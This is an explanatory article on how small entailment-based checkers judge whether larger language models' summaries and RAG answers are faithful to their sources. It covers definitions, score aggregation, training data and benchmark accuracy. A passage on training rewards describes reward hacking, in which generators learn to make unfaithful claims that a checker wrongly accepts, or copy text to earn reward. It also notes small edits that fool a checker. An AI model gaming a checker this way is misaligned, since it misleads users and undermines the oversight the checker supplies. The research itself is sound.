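# Using small entailment checkers to verify the faithfulness of more capable generators

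## What does it mean for a small model to check a larger one's faithfulness?

A language model often writes from a text supplied by a user or an application, called the *source*. It may summarise a report, or answer a question from passages that a search system has retrieved, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model that writes, the *generator*, can add to, alter or distort the source's content, and the result usually reads as smoothly as a correct one. A common safeguard is a second, much smaller model, the *checker*, which compares each statement, or *claim*, with the source and judges whether the source supports it. Checkers of this kind typically have between about 100 million and 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Generators are usually larger and more capable.

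*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers of the same name, gives a typical example based on a transcribed conversation about airlines. One speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and now labour problems. The other, Trippler, replies that the airlines do control these things, but makes an exception for weather: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A one-sentence summary states that some airlines describe weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree".

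Most of that sentence is right. Airlines do make the excuse about weather and about labour, and Trippler does reject it for labour. But Trippler accepts it for weather, so the summary attributes a disagreement to the experts that is not in the source. A claim passes only if the source supports every part of it, so the whole sentence is unsupported. In the paper's notation, a checker is a function M(D, c) that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. It should return 0 here, but a checker that compared the summary only with Trippler's opening reply would return 1.

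### Faithful, factual and entailed

A checker tests a claim only against its source. A claim is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true in the world, and it can be either one without the other. Vectara, the company behind a widely used checker called HHEM, suggests a test of the difference. The user enters "The capital of France is Berlin" as the source and "The capital of France is Paris" as the claim. HHEM flags the claim as unfaithful, although it is factual. If the claim had repeated that the capital is Berlin, it would have been faithful but false.

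*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but one generator and the journalist who wrote the reference summary both added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the source, as when another generator called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a "former London mayor".

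Whether a checker should reject the correct "2016" depends on what the checker is for, and researchers disagree. Maynez and colleagues would allow additions that are true and improve the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) also note, in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, that true additions can give readers useful background. It is less clear how often additions are true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine 500 articles and found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. But a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, reports that more than half of hallucinated entities, such as names and places, were factual. The two figures measure different things, and neither describes current generators.

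*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses the strict definition so that anyone can audit an answer by inspecting the retrieved documents alone. The strict definition also suits a small checker, because a model with a few hundred million parameters stores few facts about the world, and applying the definition requires no more of them than an ordinary reader knows.

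That ordinary reader comes from the definition of *entailment*, the relation that most checkers learn to recognise. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined it for a research competition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text T entails a hypothesis H if people can infer the meaning of H from T, interpreting both as they typically would. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the wording that became standard a year later, in which a human reading T would infer that H is "most likely true".

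This is looser than logical consequence, which requires H to be true in every possible situation where T is. In one of the competition's examples, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the PASCAL annotators still marked the pair true because the inference is very probable. They were stricter about completeness, and marked a pair false if any part of the hypothesis went beyond the text. The modern form of the task, natural language inference (NLI), sorts pairs into entailment, contradiction and neither. Checkers commonly merge the last two classes, since a claim that the source contradicts and a claim that it never mentions are both unfaithful.

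Attribution applies the same idea to a cited source. Under the test of Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a statement s is attributable to a passage P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Suppose a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, and a system answers "he was 25 years old". Someone first has to expand the answer into what it means in the conversation, which is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The answer then passes, although the passage never states an age. In effect, an answer is attributable if an identified passage entails its expanded meaning. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the quality of the source, including whether the passage is right,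 as a separate question.

Appealing to a typical reader doesn't always settle whether a claim is supported, because readers differ in what they know. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a football article that mentions "United" and a claim that mentions the "Red Devils". A model accepted the claim on the basis that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, but a human annotator who did not know the nickname might reasonably reject it. Of the paper's 1,749 test items, drawn from 14 benchmarks, about 9% were ambiguous in this or some other way, even after an automatic filter had removed statements too vague to verify. No single verdict is correct for such claims, so a checker's answer may be defensible even when it is scored as an error.

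### Four jobs for a checker

One use of a checker's verdict is to measure a generator. For its public leaderboard, launched in 2023, Vectara asks every generator to summarise the same unpublished set of articles, scores each summary from 0 to 1 with HHEM, and counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that limitations in existing detection methods later led the company to add an LLM judge, a large general-purpose model prompted to act as a checker.

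In *filtering*, the checker decides which text goes forward. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) splits each candidate answer into L sentences and compares every sentence u with each retrieved snippet e. An NLI model supplies probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction, and the score of the answer is

R = (1/L) Σ max over e of [w_ent·P_ent + w_neu·P_neu + w_con·P_con],

where the sum runs over the sentences. Each sentence thus gets credit for its best snippet, and a heavily negative weight on contradiction leads the search to abandon answers that conflict with the evidence.

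A checker used to warn users should show which part of an answer is unsupported, since a single verdict on a long answer leaves them to find the error themselves. *LettuceDetect* (2025) presents a small model that labels individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as supported or not, so that an application can highlight the doubtful phrase. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Icelandic and Danish.

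The checker's remaining job is to supply a *training reward*. The generator writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Cao and colleagues, for example, used a detector of false additions as a reward and obtained more factual summaries without pushing the generator towards copying the source text.

Training the generator on the checker's scores also puts far more pressure on the checker than its other uses do. A mistaken measurement or warning doesn't change the generator. Filtering adds some pressure, because it favors bad answers the checker wrongly accepts over good answers it wrongly rejects, but a filter can choose only among answers the generator already writes. Training changes what the generator writes. If the checker regularly accepts some kind of unfaithful claim, the generator is rewarded for making such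 claims and learns to make more of them, so an error too rare to matter in ordinary text can become common. Raising a score without doing what its designers wanted it to measure is called *reward hacking*.

This can happen even when the checker is right. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examined samples from generators that had not yet had this training and found that, for every model and corpus, the answers to a given question that copied more of the source earned more reward. A copied sentence is faithful, but it may be of little use to a user who wanted an explanation.

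### Why the checker is small

Checking even a short text can take many comparisons. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which each break down into 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. On a test set of about 13,000 claims, the paper's best checker, which has 770 million parameters, cost $0.24 to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at 2024 prices. Training requires scores for a great many answers, and Seo and colleagues consider large models impractical for producing them.

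Small models are also easy to deploy. PromptLayer, which lists models for developers, reports that the open version of HHEM uses under 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. A hospital or law firm could run such a checker on its own machines without sending documents to an outside provider. The task is also narrow, since a checker does not have to converse, write code or recall history. *LettuceDetect* argues for "lean, purpose-built models" because a model trained for one comparison can do without most of a general model's capabilities.

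### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

The optimistic argument is that checking is easier than writing. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Preparation can widen the gap, since marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key. A source is something like an answer key. The checker only has to say whether a sentence agrees with a passage, without finding the relevant facts or composing anything. Related research is also encouraging. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues showed in 2024 that supervision by a weak model can draw out a strong model's abilities, and Kirchner and colleagues trained generators to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate.

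One objection is that a model cannot recognise an error it does not understand. To catch the mistake about airlines, a checker has to work out what Trippler conceded. If it cannot understand a passage, it cannot tell a correct account from a subtly wrong one. Wei allows that checking is sometimes harder than generating. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, for example, may take longer than writing the essay, which is an awkward example for faithfulness checking.

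Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for this second view in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Overall, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging solutions. The generator's strength also mattered. In mathematics, one verifier with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake, and the verifier accepted the result.

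It is unclear how far this transfers to checking claims against a source. Those verifiers had no reference answer and tended to work out their own, which a source is supposed to make unnecessary. The problem was also not limited to small models. The verifier that fell to 17% was larger than the generator it was checking, and on strong generators' solutions GPT-4o added little more than a verifier of 7 billion parameters. Much probably depends on the claim. Matching a date to a passage takes little understanding, while judging a conclusion drawn from three pages of clinical results may take as much understanding as drawing it.

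### Counting a checker's errors

A checker can fail by accepting an unfaithful claim (a *miss*) or by rejecting a faithful one (a *false alarm*). Suppose a generator produces 1,000 claims, 100 of them unfaithful, and a checker sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful claims | 810 | 90 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Unfaithful claims | 40 (misses) | 60 | 100 |
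| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The checker is right about 870 claims, or 87%, which is less than the 90% it would score by accepting every claim. Researchers therefore prefer *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faithful claims accepted and the share of unfaithful claims rejected. The checker's balanced accuracy is (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%, while accepting everything, like guessing, scores 50%.

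How much the checker's errors matter depends on how it is used. Filtering out the claims it flags lowers the unfaithful share from 10% to just under 5% (40 of 850). Using it to warn readers is tiresome for them, because 90 of its 150 warnings are false. Using its flag rate to estimate the share of unfaithful claims gives 15%, when the true figure is 10%.

Most checkers give each claim a score and pass it if the score is above a *threshold*. Vectara recommends 0.5 for HHEM, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and *MiniCheck* uses the same value by default. Raising the threshold can only reduce misses and add false alarms, but *MiniCheck* notes that most checkers return scores near the extremes, so small changes have little effect.

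Balanced accuracy does not show which kind of error a checker makes. A stricter checker that accepted 60% of the faithful claims in the example and rejected 90% of the unfaithful ones would also score 75%. It would let through 10 unfaithful claims instead of 40, but it would reject 360 faithful ones.

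## How does an entailment checker reach its verdict?

Most small checkers split the source into passages and the answer into claims, score each claim against each passage, combine the scores, and compare the result with a threshold. A neural network does the scoring, and a few lines of ordinary code usually do the rest. That code matters because an answer can pass or fail with the same scores, depending on how the code combines them.

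### From two texts to one number

Checkers split the source partly because their models can take in only so much text at once. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) notes that RoBERTa, the starting point for several checkers, accepts 512 tokens. Splitting also makes the input more like the pairs of single sentences that NLI models are mostly trained on. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document does not support. An NLI model given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When the model compared them sentence by sentence, the unsupported sentence scored no higher than 0.04 against any sentence in the document.

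Passage size varies between checkers. SummaC, built by Laban and colleagues, uses single sentences. AlignScore, a 2023 checker, uses about 350 tokens, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024). *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a target length of 400 or 550 tokens and splits text only at the ends of sentences.

The checker usually judges the answer one sentence at a time. Some systems first have an LLM break each sentence into *atomic facts*, small statements that the checker can judge separately. The summary sentence about airlines yields four atomic facts, and only the one about experts disagreeing over weather lacks support.

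To score a pair, the model processes the passage and the claim together and produces a number z for each of the three NLI classes. A standard function, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_ent = exp(z_ent) / [exp(z_ent) + exp(z_neu) + exp(z_con)].

Checkers with only two classes do the same with two numbers. One version of FactCG, for example, compares the values that a language model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No". *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that instead writes out its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict, so there are no scores to combine.

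Suppose a source has three passages about a bridge, and an answer makes three claims about it. The scores below are invented.

| | "Work began in 1925." | "The bridge carries trains." | "The bridge opened in 1932." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Engineers began work on the bridge in 1925." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "The bridge carries two railway lines." | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| "It opened to traffic seven years after work began." | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
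| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A claim needs support from somewhere in the source, not from every passage, so its score is the highest in its column. With passages d_1 to d_M and claims c_1 to c_N,

s(c_j) = max over i of P_ent(d_i, c_j).

The answer's score is then either the mean or the minimum of its claims' scores:

S_mean = (1/N) Σ s(c_j), S_min = min over j of s(c_j).

Here the mean is (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.71 and the minimum is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes on the mean and fails on the minimum.

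The work grows with M × N. In one dataset that Laban and colleagues used, documents averaged 33 sentences, so checking a three-sentence summary takes about 100 comparisons. SummaC still processed roughly 430 documents a minute on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 to 40 for methods that generate questions from a summary and look for the answers in the document.

### Mean or minimum?

Taking the minimum score follows from the definition of faithfulness, because a single unsupported claim makes an answer unfaithful. If the bridge answer had given the opening year as 1940 and that claim had scored the same 0.20, the answer would have passed under the mean despite a plain error.

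In practice, however, the mean has done better than the minimum. On six sets of human-labelled summaries, Laban and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 72.1% for the mean and 68.8% for the minimum. Even the maximum, which uses only the score of a summary's best-supported sentence, reached 69.1%. This is probably because the scores are noisy. Suppose a checker gives a wrongly low score to 5% of faithful claims, independently of one another. An answer with ten faithful claims then has a 40% chance of failing on the minimum (1 − 0.95^10), whereas one wrong score changes the mean only slightly. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 ways of measuring faithfulness, suggests using the minimum to catch small errors in otherwise faithful texts, but notes that this causes more false alarms.

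Laban and colleagues got their result for the mean by using labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. A threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the bridge answer on its mean as well. *MiniCheck* uses one threshold for every task, so that people can apply the checker to a new task without labelled examples for tuning. A single threshold works poorly with the mean, because the effect of one bad claim depends on how many other claims are averaged with it. With nine claims at 0.97 and one at 0.20, the mean is 0.89, so extra well-supported sentences can hide an error.

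SummaC also has a version that learns part of how to combine the scores. For each summary sentence, it counts how many document sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, rather than keeping only the highest score. A small trained layer with one weight per range turns the counts into a score, and the checker averages these scores over the summary. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 artificial examples, and balanced accuracy rose to 74.4%. This version is somewhat less transparent, because a low score can no longer be traced to a particular document sentence.

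### When the evidence is in two places

The claim that the bridge opened in 1932 is faithful, but it follows only from two passages together. One gives 1925 as the year work began, and the other puts the opening seven years later. Taking the maximum over passages uses only the best single passage, so the claim keeps its score of 0.20. Taking the minimum across claims then wrongly flags the answer. Taking the mean passes it, but only because the other two claims score well.

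Taking the maximum can also make the checker miss unsupported claims. In the conversation about airlines, a passage boundary could separate Trippler's opening reply from the exception for weather. The earlier passage would then seem to support the claim that experts disagree about weather and would get a high score, which would remain the maximum whatever the later passage contained.

Lei and colleagues measured how often a claim needs more than one piece of evidence, using RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six LLMs. They used GPT-4o to turn each source into a graph in which every link is a relation between two people, places or things, then counted how many connected links, or *hops*, each faithful sentence drew on. Depending on the task, between 49% and 57% of these sentences needed at least two hops. This is an upper bound on the share that would cause a checker trouble, because connected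 facts often appear close together and a 550-token passage will usually contain both. *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document can support each faithful claim, and found no need to join documents in any of the datasets it studied. The assumption is riskier when a search system returns short extracts from several documents.

Laban and colleagues tried larger passages and found that blocks of two sentences did about as well as single sentences, and occasionally slightly better. Accuracy suffered most when they split the source into smaller pieces than the summary. When they compared whole summaries with single document sentences, the balanced accuracy of one version fell from 70.3% to 58.7%, since one sentence rarely supports a whole summary.

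### When a claim loses its context

Splitting the answer causes problems too. Suppose an answer discusses a finance minister and then continues, "He resigned in May." On its own, the second sentence doesn't identify who resigned. If the source reports that the foreign minister resigned in May, a checker may accept the claim because the source describes a man who resigned in May, even though the answer was referring to the finance minister.

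A common fix is *decontextualisation*, in which an LLM rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone ("The finance minister resigned in May"). *MiniCheck* tested this on seven datasets, with GPT-4 as the rewriter. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but no checker's average accuracy improved, and the best MiniCheck model lost 0.6 points. One explanation in the paper is that models infer the missing context fairly well, particularly when the claim and the passage already share a subject. This offers little reassurance in the minister example, where the natural inference is wrong. *MiniCheck* still recommends decontextualisation for retrieval, since a search for "He resigned in May" is unlikely to find the right document.

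Isolated sentences may also contain nothing to check. *TRUE* describes a chatbot that remarks, "I've never heard of stamps", before correctly explaining what philately is. No source could support the remark, which makes no factual claim about the source's subject. Statements like this accounted for 10 of the 62 misjudged chatbot replies the researchers examined.

It seems that small models need long answers split up, but that sentences are usually short enough to check without splitting them further into atomic facts. *MiniCheck* split single sentences into atomic facts and passed a sentence only if all its facts passed. This took two to four times the work, and its effect on balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2, depending on the checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* split whole summaries into claims, which raised the average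 balanced accuracy of a MiniCheck model with 355 million parameters from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a MiniCheck model with 7 billion from 73.5% to 71.2%.

Llama-3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, split those summaries into claims. A system that relies on a model this large to prepare its claims loses much of the saving that justified using a small checker.

### How the designs developed

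The table compares seven designs that researchers have used or built on since 2021. Some of the parameter counts and training figures for the older designs come from *MiniCheck*.

| Checker | Parameters | Training data | Unit of source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (2021) | 60 million | About 371,000 NLI pairs | One sentence |
| TRUE's NLI model (2022) | 11 billion | About 163,000 NLI pairs | Whole source |
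| AlignScore (2023) | 125 or 355 million | 4.7 million examples from seven tasks | About 350 tokens |
| HHEM (2023 onwards) | 184 million, then 110 million (open versions) | Mostly undisclosed | Whole source, within the input limit |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 355 or 770 million | 14,000 synthetic examples, plus 21,000 NLI pairs in two of three models | Passages |
| FactCG (2025) | 355 or 770 million | MiniCheck's data and about 16,700 multi-hop examples | 400 or 550 tokens |
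| FaithLens (2025) | 8 billion | Synthetic examples with explanations, then reinforcement learning | Whole source |

SummaC revived the use of NLI models to check summaries, which had seemed not to work. Earlier researchers had applied the models to whole documents and summaries, and one group measured an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues blamed the mismatch between sentence-sized training pairs and document-sized inputs, so SummaC splits both texts into sentences. Their results suggest that training data mattered at least as much. With a model trained on MNLI, a large general NLI dataset, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from factual revisions to Wikipedia, the simpler version of SummaC scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

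*TRUE*'s model does not split the source or the answer. Researchers at Tel Aviv University, Google and Meta built it by training the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a general language model, on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. The model takes the whole source as the premise and the whole answer as the hypothesis, and its entailment probability is the score. Evidence can therefore come from anywhere in the source, and there are no separate scores to combine with a mean or a minimum. However, *TRUE* found that the model sometimes missed a single wrong detail in a long text. Accuracy declined on sources longer than 200 tokens, though it held up surprisingly well beyond 500. The model is also expensive to run by the standards of small checkers. *MiniCheck* put the cost of running a version trained on more NLI data at $7.39 for its test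 set, about 30 times the cost of its own best model.

AlignScore returned to a small model and instead widened its training by recasting seven kinds of task, including question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification, as the question of whether a claim agrees with a context. For instance, a question and its answer become a claim, and the passage that contains the answer becomes the context. This produced 4.7 million examples, but many were poor. To create wrong answers, AlignScore hid the correct answer in a passage and had a model fill the gap. Wang and colleagues found that the model often filled it with the correct answer or something close to it, which the dataset then labelled as wrong. They cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it, switched to a different base model, and got a better checker.

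Wang and colleagues also showed that small edits to a claim could mislead the original AlignScore. Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97, while removing the comma from "2,000 ft", which doesn't change the meaning, lowered it from 0.98 to 0.02. Adding training examples with altered names and reformatted numbers largely fixed both problems.

HHEM is a commercial product, and Vectara has published less about how it is made. Version 1.0 accepted at most 512 tokens, a limit that later versions removed. The open version 2.1 adapts FLAN-T5-base, a small relative of T5, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a repackaged copy of the model. Its training data included the training portion of RAGTruth, but the rest is confidential. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* illustrates the improvement with a passage about the film *Boyhood* that does not mention its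 director or writers. A summary that names them scored 0.98 with the open version 1.0 and 0.26 with version 2.1. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example that Vectara chose. The leaderboard now uses a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, so outsiders cannot inspect the model behind the published rankings.

Vectara's more distinctive contribution is *calibration*, which adjusts the checker's scores so that they can be read as probabilities. Raw scores can't be read this way. Vectara's *HHEM v2* shows that they crowd near 0 and 1 even though the model is often wrong. Vectara adjusted them against human-labelled summaries, so that about 80% of texts scoring 0.8 should be faithful. The adjustment holds only for texts like those summaries. If a generator makes far fewer errors, more than 80% of its texts scoring 0.8 would probably be faithful.

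### How MiniCheck made its training data

According to *MiniCheck*, by Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett, existing checkers failed to check every fact in a claim and struggled to combine several sentences of a source. Ordinary NLI data requires neither skill, and human-labelled errors by LLMs were too scarce to train on, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce training examples by two procedures.

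*Claim to document* starts from a sentence that a person wrote. An invented example is "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains."

GPT-3.5 breaks the claim into its atomic facts, here the opening year and the trains. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the opening year, these might be "Engineers began work on the bridge in 1925" and "It opened to traffic seven years after work began." GPT-4 then writes a passage that includes all the sentences in its own words, under instructions not to state the conclusions that follow from them. The passage supports the claim, but a checker has to combine sentences to verify it.

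To get a passage that does not support the claim, the procedure leaves out one sentence and has GPT-4 write a new passage from the rest. Without the sentence about the seven years, nothing in the passage gives the opening date. Sometimes the remaining text still implies the missing fact, so GPT-4 checks whether that fact follows from the other sentence of its pair and the claim's other atomic facts. If it does, the procedure discards the passage. Checking against these few statements is more reliable than checking against the whole passage.

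Finally, the procedure merges the atomic facts in every possible combination, so a claim with n facts gives 2^n − 1 claims, including the original. The complete passage supports them all. With the seven years removed, the passage still supports "The bridge carries trains", but not "The bridge opened in 1932" or the full sentence. Since the same claim appears with passages that support it and passages that do not, a model cannot learn the right label from the wording of the claim.

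*Document to claim* starts from real documents because passages that GPT-4 writes may not resemble the documents a checker is used on. The procedure cuts each document into three parts of about equal length, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The researchers assume that each summary is faithful to its part, since LLMs seldom make mistakes on such short texts. As before, the procedure splits each summary into atomic facts and merges them into smaller claims.

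It then deletes the sentences of a part one at a time. After each deletion, a prompted LLM judges which atomic facts the shortened text still supports, and a claim counts as supported only if all its facts are. The LLM also judges each summary's facts against the other two parts of the document. These pairs are harder because writers often repeat important information in different words, so another part may support a claim indirectly or only partly.

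Both procedures create unsupported claims by removing evidence rather than by putting errors into the claims. They trained MiniCheck to detect claims that fit the subject and are mostly right but go one step beyond the text. Fewer of its training examples were claims that contradict the source. Two of the three MiniCheck models also trained on 21,000 ANLI pairs, which include contradictions, relabelled as unsupported. The third started from AlignScore and trained further on only the 14,000 synthetic examples, which was enough to outperform AlignScore.

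The best model came close to GPT-4's accuracy on the paper's benchmark. In 2024, GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much to run as the checker, but that comparison excludes the cost of the GPT-4 calls that produced the training data.

Other researchers have also found that training data can make up for size. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) compared T5 models trained on MNLI with ones trained on synthetic NLI data. The synthetic data improved the average result by 8.6% for the smallest T5, 6.9% for a larger one and 3.0% for the version with 11 billion parameters. Checkers can also train on mistakes that generators really make instead of artificial errors. For TrueTeacher, another checker, summarisation models wrote summaries of news articles and a model with 540 billion parameters labelled them, though the labels are only as good as that model's judgement.

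In *Auto-GDA*, Leemann, Petridis and colleagues use synthetic data to fit a small NLI model to a particular collection of documents. Larger teacher models provide rough labels, and the method repeatedly selects and improves the most promising examples. The small models were often more accurate than their teachers, and matched LLMs with a tenth of the computation.

### Harder examples and written explanations

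Lei and colleagues began FactCG by asking whether MiniCheck's synthetic claims were as hard as real ones. In MiniCheck's synthetic document-to-claim data, 71% of supported claims needed only one hop, compared with 43% to 51% of real sentences written by LLMs. Claims needing four or more hops made up about 1% of the synthetic data and 5% to 8% of the real sentences.

Their remedy uses the graph of relations described earlier. A program picks a chain of three or four connected relations from a document's graph, and GPT-4o writes a claim that involves everything in the chain. The document supports that claim. To make an unsupported example, the program picks a random relation from the chain and has GPT-4o remove it from the document. More examples come from two public collections of questions that require several facts to answer, with each question and its answer rewritten as a statement.

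The label follows from how the example was made, so no LLM has to judge whether the text supports the claim. Lei and colleagues consider this the main advantage over MiniCheck's method, because the checker does not inherit an LLM's errors of judgement. But GPT-4o still has to delete the relation properly. If the document mentions the deleted relation elsewhere in other words, the label is wrong. FactCG also still takes the highest score over its passages, so its training in combining facts helps only when those facts are in the same passage.

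FaithLens, released in December 2025, tackles a different shortcoming. A score of 0.2 tells a user that something is wrong without showing what. Si and colleagues took document and claim pairs from existing training sets and had a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each. They then applied three filters:

- The verdict had to match the known label.
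- The explanation had to make a smaller model more confident of the correct label.
- The example, shown to the smaller model as a demonstration, had to help with at least half of a varied set of test cases. This was meant to stop the data from narrowing to a few easy kinds of error.

After training the checker to imitate the surviving examples, Si and colleagues improved it by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described earlier for generators. A response earned one point for the correct verdict, one for the required format, and one if its explanation led an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters to the correct verdict. The last point measures the quality of an explanation only indirectly, because an explanation that quotes the relevant sentence would earn it, but so might one that just asserts the right answer confidently. It also doesn't show whether the explanation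 describes how the checker reached its verdict.

FaithLens has 8 billion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the open HHEM, and writing out an explanation takes longer than producing a score. Si and colleagues nonetheless report that FaithLens has better average accuracy than GPT-5.2 at much lower cost.

### Small checkers released in 2026

Small checkers from 2026 change different parts of the pipeline. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes the error in more detail than a single yes or no, continuing the move towards verdicts that users can interpret. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) uses paraphrases to reduce the number of labelled training examples that a detector needs.

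Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, change both how the answer is split and how the results are combined. Their checker, HallDetect, breaks the answer into atomic claims and compares each with source passages of several sizes. Short passages can match simple claims closely, while longer ones can keep together evidence that short ones would separate. HallDetect treats contradiction as more serious than other evidence and flags the whole response if even one claim is confidently contradicted. This is a compromise between taking the mean of the claims' scores and taking the minimum. A single confident contradiction cannot be averaged away, but an answer need not fail because a faithful claim, like the one about the bridge's opening, has a low entailment score. The rule is less obviously suited to invented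 additions, which the source often does not contradict.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) builds compact detectors that use a different input: statistics of a model's *attention*, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. It focuses on collecting these statistics efficiently. The paper also gives prompts for using models of up to 9 billion parameters as checkers. One prompt expresses the minimum rule in words, instructing the checker to fail a response for any invented, altered or unverifiable detail, even if everything else is correct. The same prompt includes the sentence "Leaving information out does not make it fail."

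## How accurate are small checkers on text written by stronger models?

To measure a checker's accuracy, researchers run it on texts that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful and count how often it agrees with the labels. Labelling is slow because someone has to read the source as well as the claim. By the time a test set is ready, newer generators have often replaced the ones that wrote its texts. The measured accuracy therefore applies to the generators in the test set and may not hold for later ones.

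### Progress on outdated errors

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters by pooling nine sets of labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorting the summaries into three groups by the model that wrote them. The oldest group came from systems that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group came from early transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest came from BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were the best summarisers available at the time.

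On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, checkers' balanced accuracy was about ten points lower for summaries from the newest summarisers than for those from the oldest. The learned version of SummaC fell from 78.9% to 70.3%, and QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and looks for the answers in the article, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. The older summarisers made more obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, than the newer ones. The accuracy of ChatGPT, a larger model, also fell by between 8 and 23 points across four ways of prompting it to do the checking.

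This decline did not show up in earlier comparisons because most of their summaries came from old systems. In AggreFact's own test set, these systems wrote 70% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. QAFactEval's average score on those summaries, weighted by the number from each group of systems, is about 76%, but it scored less than 62% on the summarisers people were using at the time. Tang and colleagues concluded that much of the recent progress in detection had been on summaries from outdated models.

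On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, however, QAFactEval did better on the newest group (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%), and SummaC's learned version barely changed. These summaries reword the article more heavily, and no method had scored above 68% on the oldest group, so accuracy had less room to fall.

These figures also use a separate threshold for each checker on each dataset and group of summarisers. The best thresholds were higher for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for BBC summaries. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, so even a small departure may be an error. A threshold tuned on text that copies heavily will probably be too strict for a generator that paraphrases.

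### From older summarisers to large language models

BART, PEGASUS and T5 were soon outdated too. In 2024, MiniCheck introduced LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which its best small model came close to GPT-4. The benchmark combines 11 labelled datasets and includes summaries, answers based on retrieved text, and some claims written by people. One of the datasets, RAGTruth, contains responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

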